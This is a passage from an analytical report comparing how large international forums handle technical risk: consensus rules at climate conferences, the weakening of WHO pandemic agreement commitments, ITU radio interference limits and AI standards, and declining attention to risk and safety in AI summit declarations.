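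A reluctant state also needs enough power to make its objection count, because nobody has defined consensus precisely. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican chair declared an agreement adopted over Bolivia's objection, arguing that consensus does not give one country a veto. In Doha two years later, the chair brought down the gavel while Russia was trying to object. Russia retaliated in 2013 by demanding an agenda item on how the conference makes decisions, and one of the treaty's two permanent subsidiary bodies lost a whole session to the dispute. A chair can apparently override one small state with few consequences, but not a group of powerful ones.

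A universal forum does contain more potential objectors, as the simple model of bargaining predicts, and they may object for reasons that have little to do with emissions. The few governments that stopped the conference from adopting the Copenhagen accord included Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan and Venezuela, most of which would have had no seat in a group of major emitters. But they could block the accord only because the conference decides by consensus. Judging by the climate record, this rule did more damage than the number of members, and the most persistent damage came from members that any serious climate forum would need to include.

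### Proposals for reform

In 2011, Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed that the conference be allowed to decide by a three-quarters majority once all efforts to reach consensus had failed. With 198 parties, that would require 149 votes if every party voted. In 2025, more than 200 civil society groups called for majority decisions when consensus fails. The European Parliament's researchers report that the collapse in Antalya has increased such calls.

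Oil exporters have the most obvious reason to oppose the change, since a majority could single out the product on which their economies depend. Some rich countries have worried about climate finance. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, has 134 members, two more than a two-thirds majority of the parties would need. If they voted together, they could set a finance goal without the consent of any country expected to pay for it. The three-quarters threshold would prevent that, but it would also make decisions on fossil fuels harder to pass. Some developing countries value consensus because powerful states can win over a majority through aid and pressure more easily than they can win over everyone.

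The parties would also have to get the reform through the existing process. Chatterjee and Kung report that in Antalya the parties could not agree on the agenda item about decision-making and carried it over to the next conference. The treaty allows a three-quarters vote on amendments as a last resort, but an amendment would bind only the countries that ratified it. The states most likely to use their veto could therefore keep it by not ratifying.

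Majority voting would help most with decisions that the losers do not have to carry out. The conference could vote to welcome a scientific report, commission a new one or put fossil fuels on the agenda whether or not Saudi Arabia agreed, but a vote could not make Saudi Arabia produce less oil. A forum could therefore keep consensus for obligations and use majority votes for questions of evidence and agenda, which would have settled the Katowice dispute quickly.

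Other reformers, including former UN secretary-general Ban Ki-moon and Christiana Figueres, who led the climate secretariat during the Paris talks, called in a 2024 open letter for smaller, more frequent conferences focused on carrying out existing promises. They also wanted stricter criteria for host countries, to exclude those that do not support moving away from fossil fuels. Fewer guests would make the conferences cheaper and perhaps easier for small delegations to follow. But a cap on attendance would leave all 198 parties with the same veto, and if it fell mainly on observers, it would remove scientists and campaigners but not the governments that block decisions.

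## Which risks survived the negotiation of the pandemic agreement

Between 2021 and 2025, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) negotiated a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. They left several complete drafts, so readers can follow a particular hazard, such as a laboratory accident, from the first proposal to the final wording. The drafts show what a very large forum did to technical commitments, but not what happens when a forum grows, because nearly every country could take part from the beginning. A second group with the same members but a narrower task offers a comparison.

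### An agreement that nobody can sign yet

In December 2021, the World Health Assembly set up a negotiating body open to all WHO members. The body worked on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", as WHO (2023) noted when it issued the first full text, the zero draft.

Governments were supposed to finish the agreement by May 2024 but missed the deadline. According to Health Policy Watch's *New pandemic agreement draft lands and finally text based negotiations can begin*, the officials running the talks had a week to turn often contradictory proposals into the draft for the March round. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, complained in its brief *The WHO Intergovernmental Negotiating Body Process and the revised draft* (2024) that little time remained to discuss the whole draft. The March round was meant to be the last but ended without a deal,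 and a shorter draft followed in April, as Medical Xpress' *Slimmer draft pandemic agreement released ahead of fresh talks* (2024) describes.

The assembly adopted the agreement a year later, in May 2025. In the committee vote, 124 countries voted in favour, none against and 11 abstained, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. WHO's constitution lets a two-thirds majority adopt a treaty, so a few governments could not have blocked the agreement as they can at a climate conference. The negotiators had still sought consensus on the wording.

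Governments reached the pandemic agreement partly by leaving the hardest subject to an annex. The annex is meant to set up an exchange in which countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and the companies that use them give vaccines, medicines, tests and money in return. Governments cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly has adopted the annex, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). They were due to finish it by May 2026, but WHO (2026) announced at the start of that month that they needed more time.

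After two more weeks of talks in November 2026, a co-chair reported considerable progress on sharing both pathogens and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that the new target is the May 2027 assembly. Until then no country can ratify the agreement, which needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

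### What happened to four risks

The table compares the zero draft with the text that WHO (2024) put before negotiators that April and the agreement that WHO (2025) adopted.

| Risk | Zero draft, February 2023 | Draft of April 2024 | Final text, May 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | "shall, as applicable, implement and apply" standards for laboratories that alter pathogens | "shall develop, strengthen, implement" plans that cover laboratory risks | A similar duty, "subject to the availability of resources" | Softened |
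| Spread from animals | "will identify and integrate" measures against named causes | "commit to identify and address" the causes | "shall take measures, as appropriate" | Softened |
| Sharing samples and sequences | "shall" provide both within a set number of hours | Sharing on terms "to be determined and agreed" | Rules "shall be developed and agreed" in an annex | Postponed |
| Surveillance | "shall" adopt policies to "strengthen and reinforce" it | "shall develop, strengthen, implement" plans that cover it | "shall progressively strengthen" it | Kept, but softened |

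The zero draft would have required governments to apply international oversight and reporting standards to laboratories that genetically alter organisms to make them more harmful or easier to spread. By April 2024, this had become a general duty to plan for laboratory risks, though the text still mentioned accidental exposure, misuse and release. The final text refers instead to training, safe practices and transport. It omits the zero draft's most specific technical hazard, so a government could comply without having any rule on research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

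On diseases that spread from animals, the zero draft named causes that governments should address, including the wildlife trade and changes in land use. The April 2024 draft dropped the list and left the details to a further instrument, due by May 2026. The final agreement also dropped that instrument. The verbs became more binding, changing from "will" and "commit to" to "shall", but governments also added qualifications that let each country decide how much to do.

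Some of the wording became more precise. The agreement lists subjects that national plans must cover, and in the April 2024 draft the item on spread from animals was six words long. In the final text it has about fifty words and calls for measures to reduce the risks where people and animals meet and to prevent outbreaks at their source. Measuring dilution by precision alone would therefore show an improvement, even though the depth of the commitment fell.

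The surveillance provisions changed in the same way. The final text describes in more detail what governments should look for, but only requires them to share the results with authorities inside their own territory. The zero draft would also have required them to give WHO teams rapid access to outbreak areas, and it encouraged them to review one another's preparedness. In April 2024, the negotiating text still included a monitoring system run by WHO. Under the final article on preparedness, each government assesses itself, with WHO's help if it asks. Governments must also report on how they carry out the agreement, but the content and frequency of these reports were left to be decided later.

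The rules on sharing pathogens lost the most. The zero draft would have required a government to send samples from early infections to a laboratory in a WHO network and upload the genetic sequence to a public database, within a number of hours that negotiators had not yet set. The final agreement establishes a sharing system but leaves its terms to the annex. Those terms include the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, which was in the April 2024 draft.

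Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September 2026 the negotiators working on that definition had yet to settle how to assess a pathogen's risk, whether to list examples and whether to exclude influenza. The proposed definition was also narrower than the April 2024 version, which required a pathogen to have the potential to cause an international health emergency. The newer version requires the potential for sustained transmission in humans and for a pandemic emergency, which is a higher level of alarm.

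WHO published these texts without names, so it is harder to establish which governments asked for each change. One exception is a working text that WHO (2024) displayed on screen during the March 2024 round. It records that the African group and Egypt asked negotiators to consider adding the term "authorized national laboratory", which would affect who may handle samples. The European Union was the main advocate of binding duties on prevention. Many developing countries resisted them because much of the work would fall on places where people live close to livestock and wildlife, without guaranteed funding.

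### Did demands for equity crowd out the technical work?

The EU negotiator Americo Zampetti warned in September 2026 that ideological polarisation over access to pathogens threatened to derail the whole agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). There is some support for his warning, because the duties on laboratories, animals and surveillance that governments settled in the spring of 2025 cannot take effect while the argument over benefits continues.

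Questions of distribution also took up scarce time at the end. The *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) recounts that negotiators agreed on prevention in the last week of talks, then worked for over 24 hours without a break on the final day and got stuck on technology transfer. Some countries wanted it to be strictly voluntary, while others wanted ways to compel companies to share manufacturing know-how during a crisis.

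But most of these demands weakened along with the technical content. If they had pushed it out, one would expect them to have grown stronger. The zero draft committed governments to support temporary waivers of patents and other intellectual property during a pandemic, whereas the final text has them "encourage" patent holders to give up royalties or charge reasonable ones. The draft would have given WHO 20% of the production of pandemic products, while the final text has participating manufacturers give it access "targeting 20%" of their vaccines, medicines and tests, with at least 10% as a donation. The draft also left a blank for the share of national income that governments would spend on helping other countries prepare, and the final text sets no share.

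Both technical and financial commitments therefore became weaker, as expected when every government can hold out against the duties that would burden it most. Developing countries still made some gains. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly why multilateralism needs more solidarity* notes that no earlier international agreement had required countries to work towards spreading the manufacture of medical products more widely.

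Demands from poor countries also probably don't explain why the clause on altering pathogens was lost, since that duty would have fallen mainly on countries with advanced laboratories, many of them rich. In other clauses, technical duties were hard to separate from money. A government that cannot afford a network of laboratories cannot honestly promise to run one, and the phrase about available resources reflects that. Reliable funding might have made a firmer duty acceptable, much as assistance seems to attract countries to environmental treaties with demanding targets.

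The annex makes pathogen sharing and benefits part of the same bargain. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly all the regional blocs that spoke at the September 2026 round wanted binding contracts with drug manufacturers. Precious Matsoso, who co-chaired the treaty talks, had argued in a speech quoted in *Pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest* that voluntary pledges were not enough and that "equity is not charity". Developing countries remember waiting for COVID-19 vaccines while richer countries bought far more than they needed.

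One objection to their position is that companies can often get a pathogen's genetic sequence without any treaty. Pakistan, speaking for its region in November 2026, replied that a sequence being available somewhere was not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. Its delegate said, "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back" (quoted in Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

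The African group has proposed a "federated model", in which samples and data stay with countries or regions. A manufacturer would have to accept an access agreement with whoever holds them and sign a contract with WHO to share the benefits. This would give the countries where outbreaks start much more control, but it could slow research during an outbreak. Researchers can compare sequences in a public database within hours, and any extra agreement would delay them. The final agreement requires the annex to address both traceability and open access to data, so negotiators still have to resolve the conflict.

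The dispute over equity has clearly delayed the technical duties, but there is much less evidence that it displaced them. Developing countries did not cause the delay alone, since manufacturers' home governments could end it by accepting the contracts. Whether those governments should accept depends on how likely countries are to withhold pathogens without the contracts, as one country has already done.

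### How Indonesia withheld influenza samples

In early 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's network of influenza laboratories. By then it had recorded more human deaths from the virus than any other country. The laboratories needed the samples to see whether the virus was becoming better at infecting people and to choose strains for vaccines.

Indonesia had learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without the government's consent. In a pandemic, that vaccine might have been too expensive for Indonesians, or unavailable because richer countries had already reserved much of the world's manufacturing capacity. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed national sovereignty over viruses found in Indonesia. Critics accused the government of endangering everyone, including its own citizens. The risk was real, because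 a dangerous change in the virus might have gone unnoticed for longer.

WHO's members did not agree on new terms until 2011, in the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed that they should promptly share influenza viruses with pandemic potential, and in return, companies that receive the viruses sign contracts with WHO. A vaccine manufacturer chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of its vaccine production during a pandemic or reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the laboratory network also pay half of its running costs, a share that came to about $28 million a year at the time. Much of this money goes to laboratories and surveillance in developing countries.

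The framework excludes seasonal influenza and all diseases other than influenza. It does not legally bind governments to share anything, although the contracts do bind the companies. Even so, it turned a dispute about fairness into funding for surveillance, and the pandemic agreement's 20% target closely resembles its terms.

A smaller group of vaccine-producing countries could have avoided the argument with Indonesia, but it would not have had Indonesia's virus samples. When evidence of a hazard is in countries that do not produce the technology, agreeing on terms with those countries is part of the technical work. Some evidence about AI is also in these countries, for example how a model fails in a language that few developers speak. Their governments have less leverage than Indonesia had, because a developer can record much of what its own model does wherever people use it. The developer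 can no longer do this once it has released the model for others to run.

### The same governments with a narrower task

During the treaty talks, WHO's members were also revising an older set of rules, the International Health Regulations, and they finished on time. The current version, from 2005, requires governments to detect outbreaks and to tell WHO about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. In 2022, the assembly asked a separate working group to amend the regulations. Members proposed more than 300 changes, and the assembly adopted a package by consensus on 1 June 2024, within days of the treaty's missed deadline.

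The most precise change in the amendments was a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a disease must be spreading widely across several countries or be at high risk of doing so. It must also threaten to exceed what health systems can handle and to cause substantial social or economic disruption, and it must require rapid international coordination. The adopted pandemic agreement uses the same definition (WHO, 2025). The amendments also created a committee of member states to support implementation.

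Since the two groups had the same members, breadth cannot explain why one finished a year before the other. The existing regulations probably helped the faster group a great deal. Governments had to weigh every proposal against a rule that already worked, and that rule stayed in force if they failed to agree, so nobody could threaten to leave the world without rules on reporting outbreaks. The treaty's negotiators had no such fallback and had to agree on everything from laboratory safety to patents.

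The legal form also made a difference. Amendments to the regulations take effect for every member that does not reject them in time, so countries that did nothing were bound by these amendments when they took effect in September 2025. The pandemic agreement is a treaty and binds only the countries that ratify it.

Equity was also part of the narrower negotiations to amend the regulations. African states proposed a broad definition of "health products" that ranged from vaccines to medical devices and their components. The amended regulations define relevant health products and include a mechanism for coordinating finance. This is further evidence that demands for equity need not crowd out technical rules.

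The narrow mandate does not explain the whole difference, though. The working group could leave the worst disputes, over patents and the exchange of pathogens for benefits, to the parallel treaty talks. Its success may have depended on having a second forum to handle them. The amendments it finished on time were also modest. The new committee advises and assists governments but cannot inspect or punish them.

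AI forums have no such rules to amend, so they could start with a text on a single subject, such as how quickly a government should tell others about a serious AI incident, and revise it as they learn. They would also need a separate place to negotiate access to chips and models, or those disputes would probably come up in the narrower talks.

### The United States leaves

President Donald Trump began withdrawing the United States from WHO on 20 January 2025 and ordered American negotiators to stop work on the treaty. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The US departure from the talks came too late to explain the earlier losses, because negotiators had dropped the duty on altered pathogens, postponed the details of sharing and missed the first deadline while the United States was still taking part.

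The withdrawal may have contributed to later changes. Between April 2024 and the final text, negotiators added the qualification about available resources to the prevention duties. Dawn reported that the final talks took place amid cuts to US foreign aid and threatened tariffs on pharmaceuticals. Poorer governments expecting less foreign help had good reason to promise less, although some had objected to unfunded duties long before the cuts.

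The US departure may also have made agreement easier. Matthew Kavanagh, a health policy scholar, told CIDRAP that the US absence from the final negotiations might have helped, given the administration's hostility to global public health. A government that wanted the talks to fail could have done more harm by staying in them. But if the United States stays out, the agreement will not bind a country with some of the world's largest drug companies and many of its most advanced pathogen laboratories.

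American companies could still sign contracts with WHO. If they don't, the annex will offer fewer vaccines in exchange for samples, and developing countries will have less reason to accept it. The United States also rejected the amended health regulations in July 2025, but they took effect elsewhere two months later.

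## How the International Telecommunication Union handles technical work with a universal membership

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, has 194 member states, nearly as many as the climate treaty has. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations also belong to it, according to eTrade for all's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability*. Its members can still agree on rules as specific as how much power a phone mast may leak into a neighbouring frequency band. But the ITU has also failed badly with much the same membership, most publicly at a conference in Dubai in 2012.

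Engineers do most of the technical work in study groups, standing committees that each cover a field such as network security or broadcasting. Companies can propose texts there and argue for them alongside governments. Conferences of states choose what the groups study, and they also adopt anything with the force of a treaty. Only states can vote at these conferences, though they nearly always decide by consensus. The study groups mostly produce voluntary standards, but the Radio Regulations, which govern the use of radio frequencies, are a treaty.

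### How a radio question becomes a treaty rule

Every three or four years, the member states revise the Radio Regulations at a World Radiocommunication Conference. Each conference also sets the agenda for the next, so governments choose the questions years before they have to answer them. In 2015, they listed several bands between 24.25 and 86 GHz that 5G mobile networks might use, and asked for studies of whether the networks would interfere with existing users.

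Engineers from governments, companies and space agencies then carry out the studies. They start with the interference that an existing user can tolerate, estimate how many new transmitters will operate nearby, and work out how much each may emit. Ten times as many transmitters produce ten times the total interference if each emits the same amount, so two competent studies can recommend different limits if they assume different numbers of transmitters. ITU papers describe this process for a satellite band near 52 GHz, where a working party wrote one report on how much spectrum the satellites needed and another on whether they could share it.

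A preparatory meeting collects the results in a report that sets out the options. Governments also agree on joint positions in six regional groups, such as Europe's and the Americas'. At the conference, which lasts about four weeks, delegates choose one of the options or negotiate a compromise. The result goes into the Radio Regulations, and national regulators must apply it to the companies they license.

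### Phone masts and weather satellites

Water vapour gives off a faint natural signal near 23.8 GHz. Weather satellites measure it to find out how much moisture the lower atmosphere holds, and satellites supply over 90% of the data that computer weather models use, according to Aerospace Corporation (2020). One of the bands on the 2015 list begins at 24.25 GHz, just above the 23.6–24 GHz band that the satellites observe. Every transmitter leaks some signal outside its own band, and a satellite cannot distinguish a mast's leaked signal from water vapour's.

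The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, took part in the preparations. WMO (2018) reported that the ITU's studies indicated that only a large cut in 5G's unwanted emissions would protect the satellites in every band. Governments still had to agree on the size of the cut.

The limits they argued over are in decibel watts (dBW), which express power relative to one watt. Zero dBW is one watt, and each drop of 10 divides the power by ten, so −20 dBW is a hundredth of a watt and −30 dBW a thousandth. A drop of 3 roughly halves the power. The limits apply to the power that a single station leaks into any 200 MHz of the weather band.

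| Limit for masts | dBW per 200 MHz | Milliwatts | Compared with the first adopted limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sought by the US telecommunications regulator | −20 | 10 | 20 times as much |
| Adopted in 2019 | −33 | 0.50 | – |
| Adopted for masts that enter use after 1 September 2027 | −39 | 0.13 | a quarter |
| Sought by the US weather agency | −40 to −50 | 0.10 to 0.01 | a fifth to a fiftieth |
| Sought by Europe | −42 | 0.06 | an eighth |

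The two American figures come from the American Institute of Physics report *New Global 5G Standard Worries Meteorologists* (2019). After the conference, WMO (2019) complained that the first limit could allow nearly ten times more interference than it had recommended, which implies that it had recommended about −43, close to Europe's figure. News reports earlier that year had put WMO's request much lower, at −55.

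Phones have separate limits, −29 dBW at first and −35 dBW for those that enter use after the same date. Older equipment can keep the looser limit indefinitely, so a mast that starts operating in August 2027 is allowed to leak four times as much as one that starts a month later. WMO warned that companies might build their networks faster than expected, before the tighter limit applies.

How much this will harm forecasts is uncertain. The head of the US weather agency told Congress that the level preferred by the country's telecommunications regulator would eliminate 77% of the water vapour data, but that estimate was for −20 dBW. Jordan Gerth, a meteorologist quoted by AIP, expected little effect on short-term forecasts far from cities and a greater effect on long-term forecasts downwind of them. Gerth also noted that balloons, aircraft and other satellite bands measure water vapour too.

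### Who weakened the limit

PolicyTracker, a trade publication, places Europe at the strict end of the dispute and the Americas at the relaxed end. Both regions are rich and have belonged to the ITU since its early days. A meeting of only the United States and European governments would have had the same argument, and there is little sign that the other 100 or more delegations weakened the limit. Those delegations mostly negotiated through regional groups, so the conference was more like the seven-bloc example in the bargaining model than a gathering of 165 independent states.

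The midpoint between the US regulator's −20 and Europe's −42 is −31. The first limit is slightly stricter than the midpoint and the second is much stricter, so Europe got most of what it wanted, although later and only for new equipment. Under a simple consensus model, in which the least willing state sets the rule, the limit would have stayed near −20.

One likely reason the two sides reached a deal is that both would have lost something without one. Manufacturers want to sell the same 5G equipment everywhere, which is easier when countries open the same band on the same terms. Negotiators could also trade strictness against time by agreeing on a limit that tightens later, in this case by six decibels in 2027. A summit declaration on AI gives governments neither advantage, because a phrase like "trustworthy AI" opens no market and sets no numerical limit that could be tightened on a given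 date.

The United States' telecommunications regulator and weather agency disagreed publicly, and the limits they wanted were at least 20 decibels apart, a factor of 100. The conference settled on a limit much closer to the weather agency's. The Federal Register (2024) published the regulator's order on the band only in December 2024, five years after the conference. Inside Towers' *FCC Modifies Emission Limits for Mobile Devices* reports that the new limits match the 2019 decision. American masts now face a stricter rule than the regulator had wanted. On depth and follow-through, then, the international forum did better than one of its most powerful members would have done alone, although the limit was weaker than meteorologists had asked for.

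### What went wrong in Dubai

In December 2012, the ITU's members met in Dubai to revise another treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations. The regulations date from 1988 and cover how telephone companies in different countries connect their networks and pay one another. Some governments also wanted provisions on network security and spam, and a resolution on the internet. The United States and its allies feared that these additions would give governments a basis for controlling what people say and read online.

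Late one night, the chair asked delegations to show how they felt about the internet resolution and then took it as agreed. Several protested that they had not understood this to be a decision. The next day Iran called for a vote on a different sentence, about states' right of access to telecommunication services, which passed 77 to 33 with 8 abstentions. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the treaty, 89 did, including Russia, China, Brazil and most African and Arab states. The 55 that refused or held back included the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and the members of the European Union.

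The number of members cannot explain the split, because nearly the same states had reached agreement at a radio conference earlier that year. The difference was the subject. States that wanted different limits on a transmitter's leakage could still share a measurement of it, but they disagreed about whether the ITU should have any role at all in the internet, so they could not compromise on a number in between. Voting made matters worse because, as Gilligan observed of treaties in general, the losers could refuse to join, and in this case they refused.

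Because of the refusal, even the treaty's less contentious parts, on clearer prices for mobile phone users abroad and the misuse of telephone numbers, bind only the countries that accepted the 2012 text. The 1988 version still governs relations between those countries and many of the others.

Since then the members have mostly gone back to deciding by consensus, which keeps some new subjects out. According to the DNS Research Federation, the need for consensus blocked a text at the 2024 assembly that directs the ITU's standards work. The text claimed that the move to IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, is inherently insecure, so blocking it probably spared the study groups a poor technical premise. But requiring consensus does not select for quality. Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* reports that members also rejected language encouraging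 the ITU to coordinate with the forums where engineers set most internet standards.

### A focus group on AI for health

The ITU can also set up focus groups, temporary bodies that anyone may join without becoming an ITU member. These groups do preparatory work for standards but cannot approve them. The most complete example in AI is the group on AI for health, which the ITU ran with the WHO from 2018 to 2023.

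Doctors, programmers and regulators formed more than twenty topic groups, each on a problem such as tuberculosis, skin disease or snakebite. They planned to test diagnostic systems on data the developers had never seen, so that developers could not train their systems on the answers. For instance, testers might give a system a set of unpublished skin photographs and compare its diagnoses with those of specialists.

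Wide participation has a technical use here. A system trained mostly on images of pale skin may miss disease on dark skin, and a test with photographs from only a few countries could fail to reveal the problem. More participants meant more varied evidence about the same hazard, a wrong diagnosis. The narrow question also helped, because a doctor from Kenya and an engineer from Germany can work on an error rate without agreeing about how governments should regulate AI. However, no regulator had to use the guidance and methods the group produced.

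A successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, now promotes common guidelines, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). The report also lists newer focus groups on communication networks built around AI and on embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines. It gives a total of over 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in preparation. Many of them help networks run better, for example by predicting call quality. Others directly address hazards, such as the standards one study group is writing on security threats to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and on verifying an agent's identity.

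### Who writes the standards

Critics say that nominally open meetings favour companies that can afford to send engineers to all of them. In the best-known dispute, the *Financial Times* reported in December 2019, citing leaked documents, that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were shaping ITU standards on facial recognition and video surveillance. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as national policy, so whoever drafts a standard may influence what those governments buy. The campaign group Article 19 complained that experts in human rights and data protection were largely absent from meetings on these technologies.

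Defenders of the process reply that the standards are voluntary and that any member may object to a draft. They add that a standard for storing or comparing images does not require a government to watch its citizens. Critics answer that some of the drafts went beyond technical specifications to recommend uses. Some also argue that American and European companies prefer to work in other standards bodies, some of them run by industry, and so leave the ITU's standards work to their Chinese competitors.

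The last reply is persuasive about the cause but does little to help a country that relies on the ITU. A government with nobody to read the drafts can make little use of its right to object. Under the ITU's fast procedure for technical standards, a text can pass if no member comments on it within four weeks. Governments have a larger role in approving standards with regulatory implications, but only if somebody notices those implications first.

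The weather satellites were better protected because WMO and the space agencies had the engineers, measurements and budget to oppose the mobile industry through years of studies. People whom a camera might misidentify had no comparable organisation in the study group. A forum that wants to protect its technical risk agenda may gain less from admitting thirty more governments than from paying a few specialists to represent the people who would be harmed.

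### AI summits and resolutions

The ITU is better known for AI for Good, a summit and exhibition on practical uses of AI that it has held in Geneva every year since 2017. In 2025, the summit and a related UN event drew over 11,000 people from 169 countries. ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026) reports that the July 2026 summit, which followed the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance, and another UN forum together had over 12,000 participants from 177 countries. Because the summit began as a way to promote AI's benefits, its growth did not dilute a technical risk agenda. However, the summit does draw attention and money towards uses rather than hazards, and the ITU's secretariat has asked for more funding to expand it.

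The members' own decisions on AI are much narrower. The plenipotentiary conference, the ITU's highest body, adopted its first resolution on AI in 2022. *Resolution 214* (2022) confines the work to the organisation's "mandate and core competencies", chiefly AI that makes networks more efficient and networks that support AI. The standards assembly later adopted *Resolution 101* (2024), which asks study groups to keep applying AI to telecommunications and to review their AI standards as the technology changes. That assembly, held in New Delhi, was the largest yet, with 3,700 delegates from more than 160 countries, according to TelecomTV's *ITU lays ‘solid foundation for our digital future’ at WTSA-24*.

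Neither resolution contains the word "risk", though the second mentions security, reliability and trustworthiness. The omission matters less than it would in a summit declaration, because study groups can work on specific hazards without a general statement about them. For example, they can write a standard for checking an AI agent's identity. But the ITU's mandate is limited to telecommunications, which excludes most of what governments discussed at Bletchley, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

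In *Call for AI Red Lines*, Hill (2025) asked an ITU expert group to support binding treaty provisions on the use of AI in international telecommunication services. The group was reviewing the regulations that had split the ITU's members in Dubai.

The United States, by contrast, proposed restricting the ITU's work on AI. Before the plenipotentiary conference in Doha in November 2026, it called for replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the 2022 resolution, deleting references to shared concerns, and prohibiting ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* describes this proposal and others, which it calls modest, from African, Arab and European groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Vietnam together. President Trump had announced the change of name at the UN General Assembly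 in September, according to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). The resolution had grown partly out of a joint proposal by the United States and Canada, so here too the most drastic pressure came from a powerful, long-standing member.

A ban on governance work might have kept the ITU out of another dispute like the one in Dubai. It could also have stopped useful technical work, since engineers and regulators can often use the same method to test an AI system.

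In Doha, 158 of the 179 participating states signed the final texts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. That is 88%, compared with 62% of those entitled to sign in Dubai. The states agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies" (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*), support international AI standards, and help developing countries build skills. Security is therefore among the priorities for the next four years, alongside efficiency and training. The published summary still uses the term "AI", which suggests that the new name did not win consensus. Only authorised ITU users can open the provisional final texts, so the public cannot yet check whether the proposed ban on governance work also failed.

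## What the AI summits and the UN Global Dialogue put on their agendas

The AI summits have no standing study groups like the ITU's, so the texts governments endorse at the end of each summit are the best record of what they agreed to work on. These texts cover hazards much less than they did in 2023, and most of the drop came between the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the Paris summit in February 2025. The host, the guest list and the US government all changed in those nine months, but dated documents help show which change mattered most.

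### Five meetings compared

The table covers the four summits and the first session of the UN dialogue.

| Meeting | States taking part | States endorsing the text | Who set the agenda | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 and the EU | 28 and the EU | United Kingdom | Declaration |
| Seoul, 2024 | 28 and the EU | 10 and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers) | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Leaders' declaration, ministers' statement |
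| Paris, 2025 | Over 100 | 57 and the EU | France, with India as co-chair | Statement |
| New Delhi, 2026 | At least 87 | 87 and the EU | India | Declaration |
| UN dialogue, 2026 | 163 | No endorsement needed | UN General Assembly and two co-chairs | Co-chairs' summary |

Velasco and colleagues describe the Seoul participants as the same 28 as at Bletchley, but the countries listed in the summit texts differ slightly. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists Brazil, China and Ireland. The ministers' statement in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) omits all three and adds Mexico and New Zealand. China's absence is more serious than Ireland's, because Ireland belongs to the EU, which signed.

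Most of the founding countries stayed with the series as it grew. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 22 signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) in Paris. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States did not. A year later, all of the 28 except Nigeria and Turkey endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. Those 26 made up less than a third of the countries that endorsed it.

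The texts also differ in the dangers they describe and in what governments promised to do.

| Text | Specific hazards | Main promises |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Misuse of frontier AI and loss of control over it, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | Support a research network on frontier safety |
| Seoul, ministers | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Work on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |
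| Paris | Damage to the integrity of information | Launch a platform for public-interest AI; study AI's effects on energy and jobs |
| New Delhi | None, apart from the strain on energy and natural resources | Take note of voluntary principles, platforms and guides |
| UN dialogue (points of convergence) | Harm to children | None |

### Counting "risk" and "safety"

The table below covers the body of each text, without its title, headings, footnotes and list of signatories. It also leaves out the annex on safety science that the leaders in Seoul adopted. The counts include every "risk", "risks" and "risk-based", and every "safety", including those in the names of summits and institutes, but not "safe". A hyphenated word counts as one. Text lengths are rounded to the nearest ten words.

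| Text | Words | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Risk" per 1,000 words | "Safety" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1,140 | 18 | 12 | 16 | 11 |
| Seoul, leaders | 680 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Seoul, ministers | 1,770 | 22 | 20 | 12 | 11 |
| Paris | 790 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| New Delhi | 890 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The word "safety" appeared at the same rate in Seoul as at Bletchley, even though the Seoul hosts had widened the programme. In Paris its rate fell by more than half, and the word "risk" nearly disappeared.

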